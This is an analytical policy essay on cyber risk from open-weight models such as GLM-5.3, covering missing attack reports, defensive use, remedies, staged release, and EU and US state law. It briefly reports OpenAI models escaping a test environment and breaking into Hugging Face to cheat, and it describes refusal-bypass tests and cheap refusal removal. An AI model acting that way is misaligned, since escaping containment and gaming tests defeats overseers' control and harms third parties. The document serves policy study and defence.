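Anthropic published its tests of GLM-5.3 on September 29, 2026. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the model's weak safeguards significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, and added that defenders could benefit from the same capabilities. On October 6, Lambert replied that there was little public evidence that much had changed, although the weights had been public for more than a month. Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

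He also wrote that if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked as open weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sharp increase in risk.

How much should the silence count? Take an invented example. Somebody starts out 50 percent sure that attackers have used the model in a serious attack. If they have, there is a 20 percent chance that someone would have publicly attributed the attack to the model by now. Leaving aside false attributions, the probabilities of silence are

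attack, but no attribution: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

no attack: 0.5 × 1 = 0.50

and the new estimate is

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.50) = 44 percent

The absence of reports lowers the estimate by only about 6 percentage points. If the chance of attribution had been 60 percent, the estimate would have fallen to 29 percent.

A low figure seems right for October 6. In the cases above, investigators could name the model because attackers had exposed their files or written the model's name into a program. Evidence of use can also exist for weeks before the public hears of it. The bank attacker's prompts to GLM were all at least two days old when Lambert wrote, but Zscaler did not publish its findings until October 21. Those findings do not show that the attacker used GLM-5.3.

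Lambert has a good answer to this, because he was arguing against predictions of a much larger harm. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), which quotes his earlier post, describes the warnings as a falsifiable prediction that open-weight models would cripple cyber infrastructure. People would notice widespread failures of banks or power grids even if nobody could identify the model behind them. If the chance of noticing is 90 percent, the same calculation lowers the estimated probability that such harm has occurred from 50 percent to 9 percent. The absence of reports is therefore strong evidence against an immediate catastrophe but weak evidence against quiet espionage.

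He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

Those who share Anthropic's concern can reply that a month is too short for attackers to build a new model into their operations, and that the most capable attackers will not advertise their use of it. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe, who worked on AI security at Meta, similarly expects attackers to search for unknown flaws "in the shadows", where no host can watch them. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, he also discusses how states will further train models such as GLM and Kimi for use as cyber weapons, though the interview also covers why AI has so far favoured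 defenders.

Anthropic bases its claim about available capability on tests, so the claim doesn't require an attack to have happened. Blanco notes that the simulation Anthropic used to test three ways around refusals did not execute any code. The success rates of 64 to 100 percent therefore measure how often the model complied, and other tests are needed to determine whether its help would have worked.

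Lambert reconsidered his view on October 30, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October". He still largely stood by his post but was "nervous about it", and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period. Disclosures also rise when defenders use AI to find and fix flaws, so the wave is not enough to settle the dispute.

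The two positions conflict less than the argument suggests. Attackers probably did gain a useful tool in August, and by early October it had caused no visible disaster. The two sides still disagree about how much damage will follow, and Lambert thinks it will take years to find out. Security firms could help by publishing how many attacks they investigated and in how many they could identify the model. Readers could then estimate the chance of attribution, which the invented example assumed to be 20 percent.

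### Defensive use

Developers also get no logs from defenders who run a model privately, so beneficial use is hard to count too. One case is public because the company involved described it. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat.

Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading hosted models. The analysis required sending them real attack commands and malicious code, which their safeguards blocked because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which also kept its sensitive data in-house. AI agents went through more than 17,000 recorded actions, reconstructed the order of events, and separated real damage from decoys. The company said this took hours instead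 of the usual days.

The opinion piece *when guardrails go wrong*, which favours open models, calls this a clear example of how they make cyber defence easier. For incident response, that seems right. But Hugging Face is also the main distributor of open-weight models, and GLM-5.2 was useful because it will work on attack code no matter who asks, which also helps attackers. A developer of hosted models could give approved investigators a version with fewer filters, but the investigators would need approval before an emergency and would still have to send their data to another company.

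Z.ai claims a larger benefit. According to Axios, the company says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. The figure does not show how many of these flaws have been fixed, or how many would have been found by other tools. Still, because private use is hard to see, there may be unreported defensive work as well as unreported attacks.

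### What each remedy reaches

When a tester finds a fault in a hosted model, the developer can change the service for everyone. Once the weights are public, there are several partial remedies, each reaching different copies.

| Remedy | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A corrected version | Hosts and users who switch to it | Old copies and derivatives made from them |
| Removal from a hosting site | Future downloads from that site | Downloaded copies and copies posted elsewhere |
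| Licence terms | Organisations that somebody can identify and sue | Anonymous users, and uses the licence allows |
| A warning | Owners who read it and want to act | Malicious users |
| Fixing the systems at risk | No copies, but it limits the harm any copy can do | Harm that does not depend on a fixable weakness |

A corrected version works best when users want the correction. Suppose a model follows hostile instructions hidden in emails. A company using it as an assistant has good reason to switch, and a commercial host can protect all its customers by replacing one file. The correction does not carry over to models already fine-tuned from the old weights, so their makers must repeat the fine-tuning on the new version and test the result. But a criminal will keep the old copy if the correction makes the model refuse more harmful requests.

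#### Removal and the example of ARTEX

Nobody can count private copies of a model, but outsiders could count many copies of ARTEX because every version's online control page has the same small icon. The comparison is imperfect because ARTEX is a program, not a set of weights. Its developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8, 2026, citing misuse. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) describes a search that found 8,427 of these control pages between June 1 and November 24, only 831 of which had appeared before the removal. An English translation went up on GitHub the day the original came down, and the Vapor Panda server that CrowdStrike studied began its attacks nine days later.

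The removal did not stop people from copying the program, but it may not have caused the spread. News of the bank attacks was drawing attention to ARTEX at the same time, and many of the control pages belonged to researchers and professional security testers. A page that moved to a new address also counted twice.

Removing the original ARTEX hacking tool may have made the remaining copies less trustworthy. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that one copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to get in. Someone who can no longer download an original model faces a similar risk from copies, unless they have a trusted checksum to compare them with.

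Blanco reports, citing Anthropic, that within days several developers published versions of GLM-5.3 without refusals, even though a very large model is harder to copy casually than a small program. Taking down Z.ai's original page would not have removed these versions. A hosting site could use lineage to find and delete many of them, but only on its own servers.

#### Licences and warnings

A licence can influence large companies and commercial hosts, which have money and reputations to lose. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the permissive MIT licence, so it had little chance of using the licence against misuse. A stricter licence on the next version would generally not withdraw the permissions already granted for GLM-5.3. To enforce even strict terms, a developer has to identify the user and find a court that can act, which is hardest with the people most likely to attack a bank.

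A warning can reach the owners of private copies that appear on no public list, as long as those owners watch for warnings. A useful warning identifies the exact checkpoints that have the fault and lists their checksums. It should also name known derivatives, since someone using a model three generations removed may not recognise the original's name.

Public warnings about a fault are riskier for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A tester who finds a fault in a hosted model can tell the developer privately, wait for the repair and then publish the details, but some vulnerable copies of an open-weight model will remain however long the tester waits. The tester can describe the fault and its consequences without publishing a working attack, but this makes it harder for others to confirm the finding.

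#### Fixing the systems at risk

Fixing a browser flaw that a model can exploit protects the browser's users from every copy of that model, including private ones, and from hosted models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a call to action that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued in June. In Uren's reading, the agencies no longer believe that anyone can restrict powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users. Saxe similarly wants the debate to move beyond denying attackers access to the best models.

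The blogger jyn points out in *a year to fix security* that models can now find and repair flaws faster than people can. Somebody still has to install the repairs, though, which may be slow in a hospital or factory with old equipment. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. In a test by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack within eight hours, which suggests that owners may have little time to install a repair.

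Other kinds of misuse cannot be fixed this way. Saxe expects criminals to use fine-tuned open-weight models for long-running scams in which the victim comes to trust a false friend or lover. Banks can delay suspicious payments and the police can warn people, but no update can make the public immune to fraud.

### Testing before the irreversible step

None of these remedies recalls a copy, so it is most useful to find a fault while the developer still holds every copy. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step, for example from vetted partners to a hosted service and then to public weights. Findings from testing and use in the earlier stages can change the decision to publish the weights.

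Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a fault serious enough to keep it private, and the hosted stage would reveal half of such faults. If the developer withholds the model whenever it finds one, the chance that a published model has a serious fault is

(0.10 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.10 × 0.5) = 5.3 percent

If the developer publishes the weights regardless of what the tests find, the chance stays at 10 percent. Repairs made during the hosted stage could lower it, but only if they change the weights themselves.

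Z.ai fixed the length of its two-week delay in advance and planned to use the time to test and strengthen GLM-5.3's safeguards. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once it was published.

Two weeks before GLM-5.3 appeared, Thinking Machines proposed releasing models in stages. Its options include monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. A developer may also hold a model back and publish it later, once defences have improved. The main difference from Z.ai's approach is that each stage should begin when the evidence supports it rather than on a set date.

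Hosted fine-tuning is especially useful here because outsiders can measure how little training it takes to remove a model's refusals while the developer still controls the resulting copies. Outsiders cannot edit weights directly or merge models this way, so hosted fine-tuning covers only some of the changes that publication allows. The logs from this stage will probably also understate misuse, because an attacker who knows that the weights will be released has good reason to wait for a copy that nobody monitors.

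#### Too short and too unequal

Z.ai's two-week delay left little time to repair software. If a partner had found a flaw on the third day, the software's developer would have had eleven days to write and distribute a fix before the weights came out. Researchers who report flaws commonly allow 90 days. The first government assessment of GLM-5.3 came out after the weights, so it could not have influenced the decision to publish them.

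Some defenders had a much longer head start because Anthropic had given them Mythos Preview in April. Fasano and colleagues credit that programme with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks. Partners of the closed developers may therefore get a similar head start on the next open-weight models, while everyone else gets whatever delay the open-weight developer chooses.

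Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai objected to this inequality, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not only a few closed-model companies. Yet Z.ai's own delay also favoured partners it had selected. A separate Z.ai programme partly addresses the inequality by letting maintainers of open-source projects have a GLM model scan their code. They get a list of flaws to repair without needing the weights or the skill to run them.

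A longer delay gives partners more time to make repairs but prolongs their advantage over everyone else. Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders need access to capable models to build defences, but that each expansion of access also includes more people who could misuse the models. It adds that the stages must move quickly, or the lessons will be out of date.

Delay is also less useful when an equally dangerous model is already public, because it keeps the new model from defenders while attackers use the old one. GLM-5.3 was a better candidate for a longer delay because CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. If Z.ai had given CAISI the weights privately on August 14 and CAISI had needed the same 20 days, the assessment would have been ready on September 3, six days after Z.ai actually published the weights. A Chinese company may not want to give an unreleased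 model to an American agency, but it could make the same arrangement with an institute in its own country.

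## Which release "after release" refers to

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 34 days after Z.ai first offered the model as a hosted service and 20 days after Z.ai published the weights. By then, other developers had already posted copies without refusals. Most people would call this a test "after release", but the phrase could refer to any of four events:

- first hosted access, when people outside the developer can start sending the model requests;
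- publication of the weights, when anyone can download them;
- publication of a derivative, when somebody posts a changed version of those weights;
- installation, when a company puts a particular copy into a product.

Not every model goes through every step. A developer may publish weights without hosting the model, and a company may install a derivative without publishing it.

An invented timeline shows how one test can fall after some of these events and before others.

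| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | A developer offers checkpoint A through its API |
| April 1 | The developer publishes A's weights |
| May 10 | An institute tests A, which refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests |
| June 1 | A stranger fine-tunes A on medical texts and publishes the result, B |
| July 15 | A hospital installs a 4-bit copy of B in its records system |

The hospital's software vendor could truthfully write that an independent institute had tested the model after release. The test took place 70 days after first hosted access and 39 days after the weights came out, but 22 days before B existed and 66 days before the hospital installed its copy. The hospital needs to know how a 4-bit copy of B behaves with the hospital's prompts and tools, and nobody has tested that.

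Similarly, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 after its release as a hosted model but before the release of its weights.

### The case that the phrase is incoherent

A critic could argue that "after release" makes no sense for open weights, rather than merely being ambiguous. An inspector who tests a new car after it goes on sale has a standard car to test, a finite list of variants, and a manufacturer that can recall them all. A hosted model is roughly similar, but an open-weight model has no standard version, no finite list of variants, and no developer who can recall every copy.

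The copies of an open-weight model that people use differ in weights, precision, serving software and prompts, and new versions keep appearing. At the rate Qwen was gaining derivatives, about 4,000 more would appear during a 20-day test. No party can correct them all, and a tester who finds a fault may not know whom to tell. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution in different countries, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm.

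The lack of a single object doesn't by itself make the phrase incoherent, because hosted models have the same problem to a lesser degree. In August 2025, two customers could send the same request to Claude and reach servers with different faults. Open-source software also has many modified versions, yet people still consider it meaningful to test a release of Linux.

A more serious problem is that no one can correct every copy. Most people who run a faulty version of Linux want the fix, but criminals will keep a model that helps them with cyberattacks.

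### Three replies

One reply is that a checkpoint is a definite object, a file with a checksum. The statement that A refused 95 of 100 requests on May 10, in a given configuration, stays true whatever people later do to their copies.

Derivatives can be treated the same way, since each has its own release. B came out on June 1, so a test of B on June 20 is a test after B's release. This works for anything published as a file. It works less well for private copies, and for adapters, which a user can attach to a checkpoint at the moment of use, creating a combination that has a first use but no release.

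Another reply is to track the worst result anyone has obtained from the weights instead of trying to test every version. The worst result obtained within an attack budget B is a lower bound on C*(B), the most dangerous capability someone could get from the weights with that budget, and this known bound has a definite value on any date. Suppose the highest score anyone has reached with A for under $5,000 is 20 percent in April, and a better agent program raises it to 31 percent by October. Both entries are correct for their dates, even though people can still make new versions. A record that stays flat is harder to interpret, because it may only mean that nobody tried to raise it, so each entry should include how much effort testers had made.

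### What the replies are good for

Whether these replies succeed depends on what the test is for.

A developer deciding whether to publish weights needs to know what other people could make from them. Testing the current checkpoint doesn't answer this, and the derivatives don't exist yet. An estimate of C*(B) addresses this question, but the developer needs it before the weights are public, so a test "after release" is useful for this decision only if "release" means hosted access. The person who made B has an easier decision because anyone could already modify A. Publishing B adds little danger unless the fine-tuning taught it something dangerous, which a direct comparison of A and B could reveal.

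Only someone who controls a copy and wants to fix it can repair a fault, so recording the worst known results does not repair it. For repairs, it is most useful to treat each derivative as having its own release, because B's maker can publish a corrected B and the hospital can install it. Knowing that the fault came from A helps other makers know where to look.

A warning has to identify the files at fault, so it depends on clearly defined checkpoints. But a company that maintains a web browser needs to know how good the best available attack has become and what it costs, whichever derivative the attacker uses, so that it can decide how quickly to patch the browser. It can learn this from the running record, but not from a test of any single checkpoint.

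The record is also the best guide to the next release. Suppose a developer's three earlier models gained 6, 9 and 30 points on a hacking test in the year after publication, as outsiders found better ways to modify and use them. If the next model scores 15 points below the highest score the developer considers acceptable, a gain of 6 or 9 points would keep it within that limit, but a gain of 30 would put it 15 points over. Three cases are too few for a forecast, but they show that a 15-point margin may not be safe.

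The claim that "the model passed its tests after release" is therefore incoherent if "the model" means everything that people can make from the weights. Naming the checkpoint, the date and the event avoids this problem, as in "An institute tested checkpoint A on May 10, after publication of its weights". The hospital would have known from that sentence that nobody had tested B.

### Placing a model on the EU market

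Legal duties need a definite starting point, so lawmakers have had to choose among these events. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they are not binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

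A provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. This can be through an API, a public download, a chatbot or a mobile app. If a developer hosts a model in March and publishes its weights in April, it places the model on the market in March, and on this definition the April publication is not a second placing. Someone who posts an uncensored copy purely as a hobby may not be placing it on the market.

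The Commission also treats a model as starting with its large initial training run and including every change its provider makes afterwards. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would therefore count as one model if they came from the same run, even though their hacking abilities differ greatly. Although this definition is poor for testing, it makes sense for regulation because it stops a provider from escaping its duties by giving an update a new name.

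A company that builds somebody else's model into a product may become the provider of an AI system and take on separate duties under the Act. The hospital's software company could be such a provider. If the Act classes the system as high-risk, most of those duties have been postponed by a July 2026 amendment, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). They now start in December 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment and education, and in August 2028 for safety components of regulated products.

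### The one-third rule for modified models

The Commission treats someone who modifies another provider's model as the provider of a new model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models). It uses computing power as an indicator, so a modifier normally becomes a provider if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

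The unit is the FLOP, one basic arithmetic operation on a computer. For many language models, the Commission accepts the approximation

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Take an invented model with 400 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

original training: 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

one third of that: 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This model is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Now suppose somebody fine-tunes all its weights on 10,000 examples of compliance with harmful requests, each 500 tokens long. That is 5 million tokens in total, so the modification takes

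6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10⁶) = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

or one millionth of the threshold. Because the number of weights is the same in both calculations, it cancels out. To become a provider, the modifier would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original amount.

A modifier who doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. Anthropic's removal of GLM-5.3's refusals, which took about 2,200 GPU-hours, makes a useful test case. The Commission's own examples assume that an H100 chip can do 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half that speed in practice. With those figures, the removal took at most

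2,200 × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP

The higher fixed threshold is about 850 times as large, and even the lower one is more than eight times as large. Directly editing refusals out of the weights can take no training compute.

At the price Anthropic paid, the higher threshold corresponds to about $3.7 million. An attacker with a seven-figure budget, like the one in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, could therefore spend one or two million dollars making a model better at biology or hacking without counting as a provider.

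#### Compute as a measure of change

The Commission chose compute because a modifier can estimate it fairly easily and because it applies in the same way to large and small models. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's safeguards have changed, though it is a reasonable measure of how much the model has learned. A person who spends a few thousand dollars removing a model's refusals can greatly change its risk. This seems to meet the Commission's general test of a significant change, even though it falls far below the compute threshold. The Commission could in principle still treat that person as a provider, because the threshold is only indicative and the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment.

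One of the Commission's reasons for the rule is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk, so the modifier should assess it. By the same logic, the original provider can foresee cheap refusal removal and should assess it before publishing the weights. That is a fair division of work for a $4,400 modification. It is less convincing for a $3 million one, which is also below the threshold but much harder to foresee.

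Control of the weights also matters. If a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through an API but never receives the modified weights, the original provider may count as the one who modified the model.

A provider calculating a merged model's total compute has to include the compute used to train the combined weights. The guidelines do not specify whether this rule also applies to modifications. If the Commission applied it to them, someone who averaged two large models with separate origins could pass the one-third threshold in minutes without training anything.

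### Duties after release under the EU Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to assess risk throughout a model's life. After a model reaches the market, they collect evidence about its effects, for example by monitoring software repositories, known malware and public forums. These methods can work for open-weight models too.

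Signatories also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as one already shown to be safe. Publishing the weights gives evaluators the official checkpoint. If the company also has an internal version that was not trained to refuse, it would still have to supply that version separately. Evaluators would then not have to remove the refusals themselves. A company cannot normally delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days.

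Each signatory writes a report for the EU's AI Office on why a model's risks are acceptable, and updates it if something seriously undermines that reasoning. Better evaluation methods are one of the listed grounds for an update. If someone found a cheap way to get new hacking skills out of a year-old checkpoint, the developer would have reason to revise its report even though the file had not changed. A signatory also updates the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and possible uses have stayed the same. A developer could argue that a published file never changes, and the regular updates might then stop while outsiders kept finding more dangerous ways to use the model.

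Publishing the weights of a model that was previously only hosted should usually count as grounds for an update under the Code, although the Code's examples do not include it. Publication removes the system-level safeguards that the case for a hosted model's safety tends to rely on.

#### How the Code treats open weights

The safeguards must be robust enough for the way the company releases the model, and the Code lists fine-tuning attacks among the things they should withstand. No known safeguard fully meets that standard for open weights. The Code also suggests staged release, including not publishing the weights at first.

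Duties to protect a model's weights from theft end once anyone can download them. They also do not apply to a model less capable than one already available for download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but it means one company's open release can relax another's duties.

When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, signatories add a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been. To set that margin, they need a record of how far outsiders' results exceeded earlier estimates. Petropoulos and colleagues objected that decisions to publish weights rest solely on developers' judgement, without shared standards. The Code only partly answers this objection, because each company still sets its own acceptance criteria.

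If a risk becomes unacceptable, a signatory may have to withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also had the power to require a recall and to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall of open weights could probably stop commercial hosting in the EU, but not private use.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. They run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved. Since the developer of an open-weight model may never learn this, the Code has signatories tell people who modify their models, among others, how to report incidents. That will help with accidents, but criminals will not report their own misuse.

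The EU rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to Mayer Brown, providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the July 2026 amendment did not roll back anything already in force.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, which they define as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the hypothetical model, trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would fall under the strictest EU rules but not under any of these state laws.

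| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | Starts January 1, 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| When a developer must publish a transparency report | New or substantially modified model | New or substantially modified model | New or substantially modified model |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
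| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |

The Illinois dates come from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the 72-hour figure for New York and confirms that California's law has been in force since January. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit requirement is the main way Illinois goes beyond the other two states.

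#### Deployment

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer deploys a model by making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition covers both hosted access and public weights, but excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A private test by an outside institute is therefore not a deployment. Giving partners access so they can use the model to find flaws in their own software probably counts as one.

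Suppose a developer deploys a frontier model through an API, publishes its transparency report, and publishes the model's weights a month later. Publishing the weights can't be undone, but on a plain reading California's law doesn't require a second report, because the model is neither new nor modified. A large developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must still explain in its safety framework how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model. This presumably includes a decision to publish weights, but the law lets the developer decide what the review covers.

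The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that preceded the final bill, has almost the same definition of deployment. It also requires large developers to keep each audit report for as long as the model "is deployed plus 5 years". Deployment of a hosted model ends when the service closes, but deployment of open weights could end when the developer removes its own download page or continue for as long as others pass copies on.

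#### Modification

All three states mostly let large developers define, in their own frameworks, when a model has changed enough to need a new report. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this rule for New York, and the California and Illinois texts include it too.

People who modify somebody else's weights will rarely have duties under these state laws. California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train the model. Anthropic used less than a twenty-thousandth of that to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers in New York either. The invented hospital and its software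 company would therefore have no duties under New York's law.

#### Later incidents

The California and Illinois laws count unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised modification of them, as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. This definition suits stolen weights, but a permissive licence such as GLM-5.3's authorises everyone to modify the weights, so a death caused by a modified copy would not meet it. The developer would have to report the death only if it fell into another category, such as harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the laws require more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

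These definitions are stricter in one respect than the usual comparison with existing models. California and Illinois exclude information that people could already get in a similar form, but only if the source, such as a book or website, is "other than a foundation model", the laws' term for a broad, general model. A developer therefore can't dismiss a danger because another open-weight model already gives the same answer.
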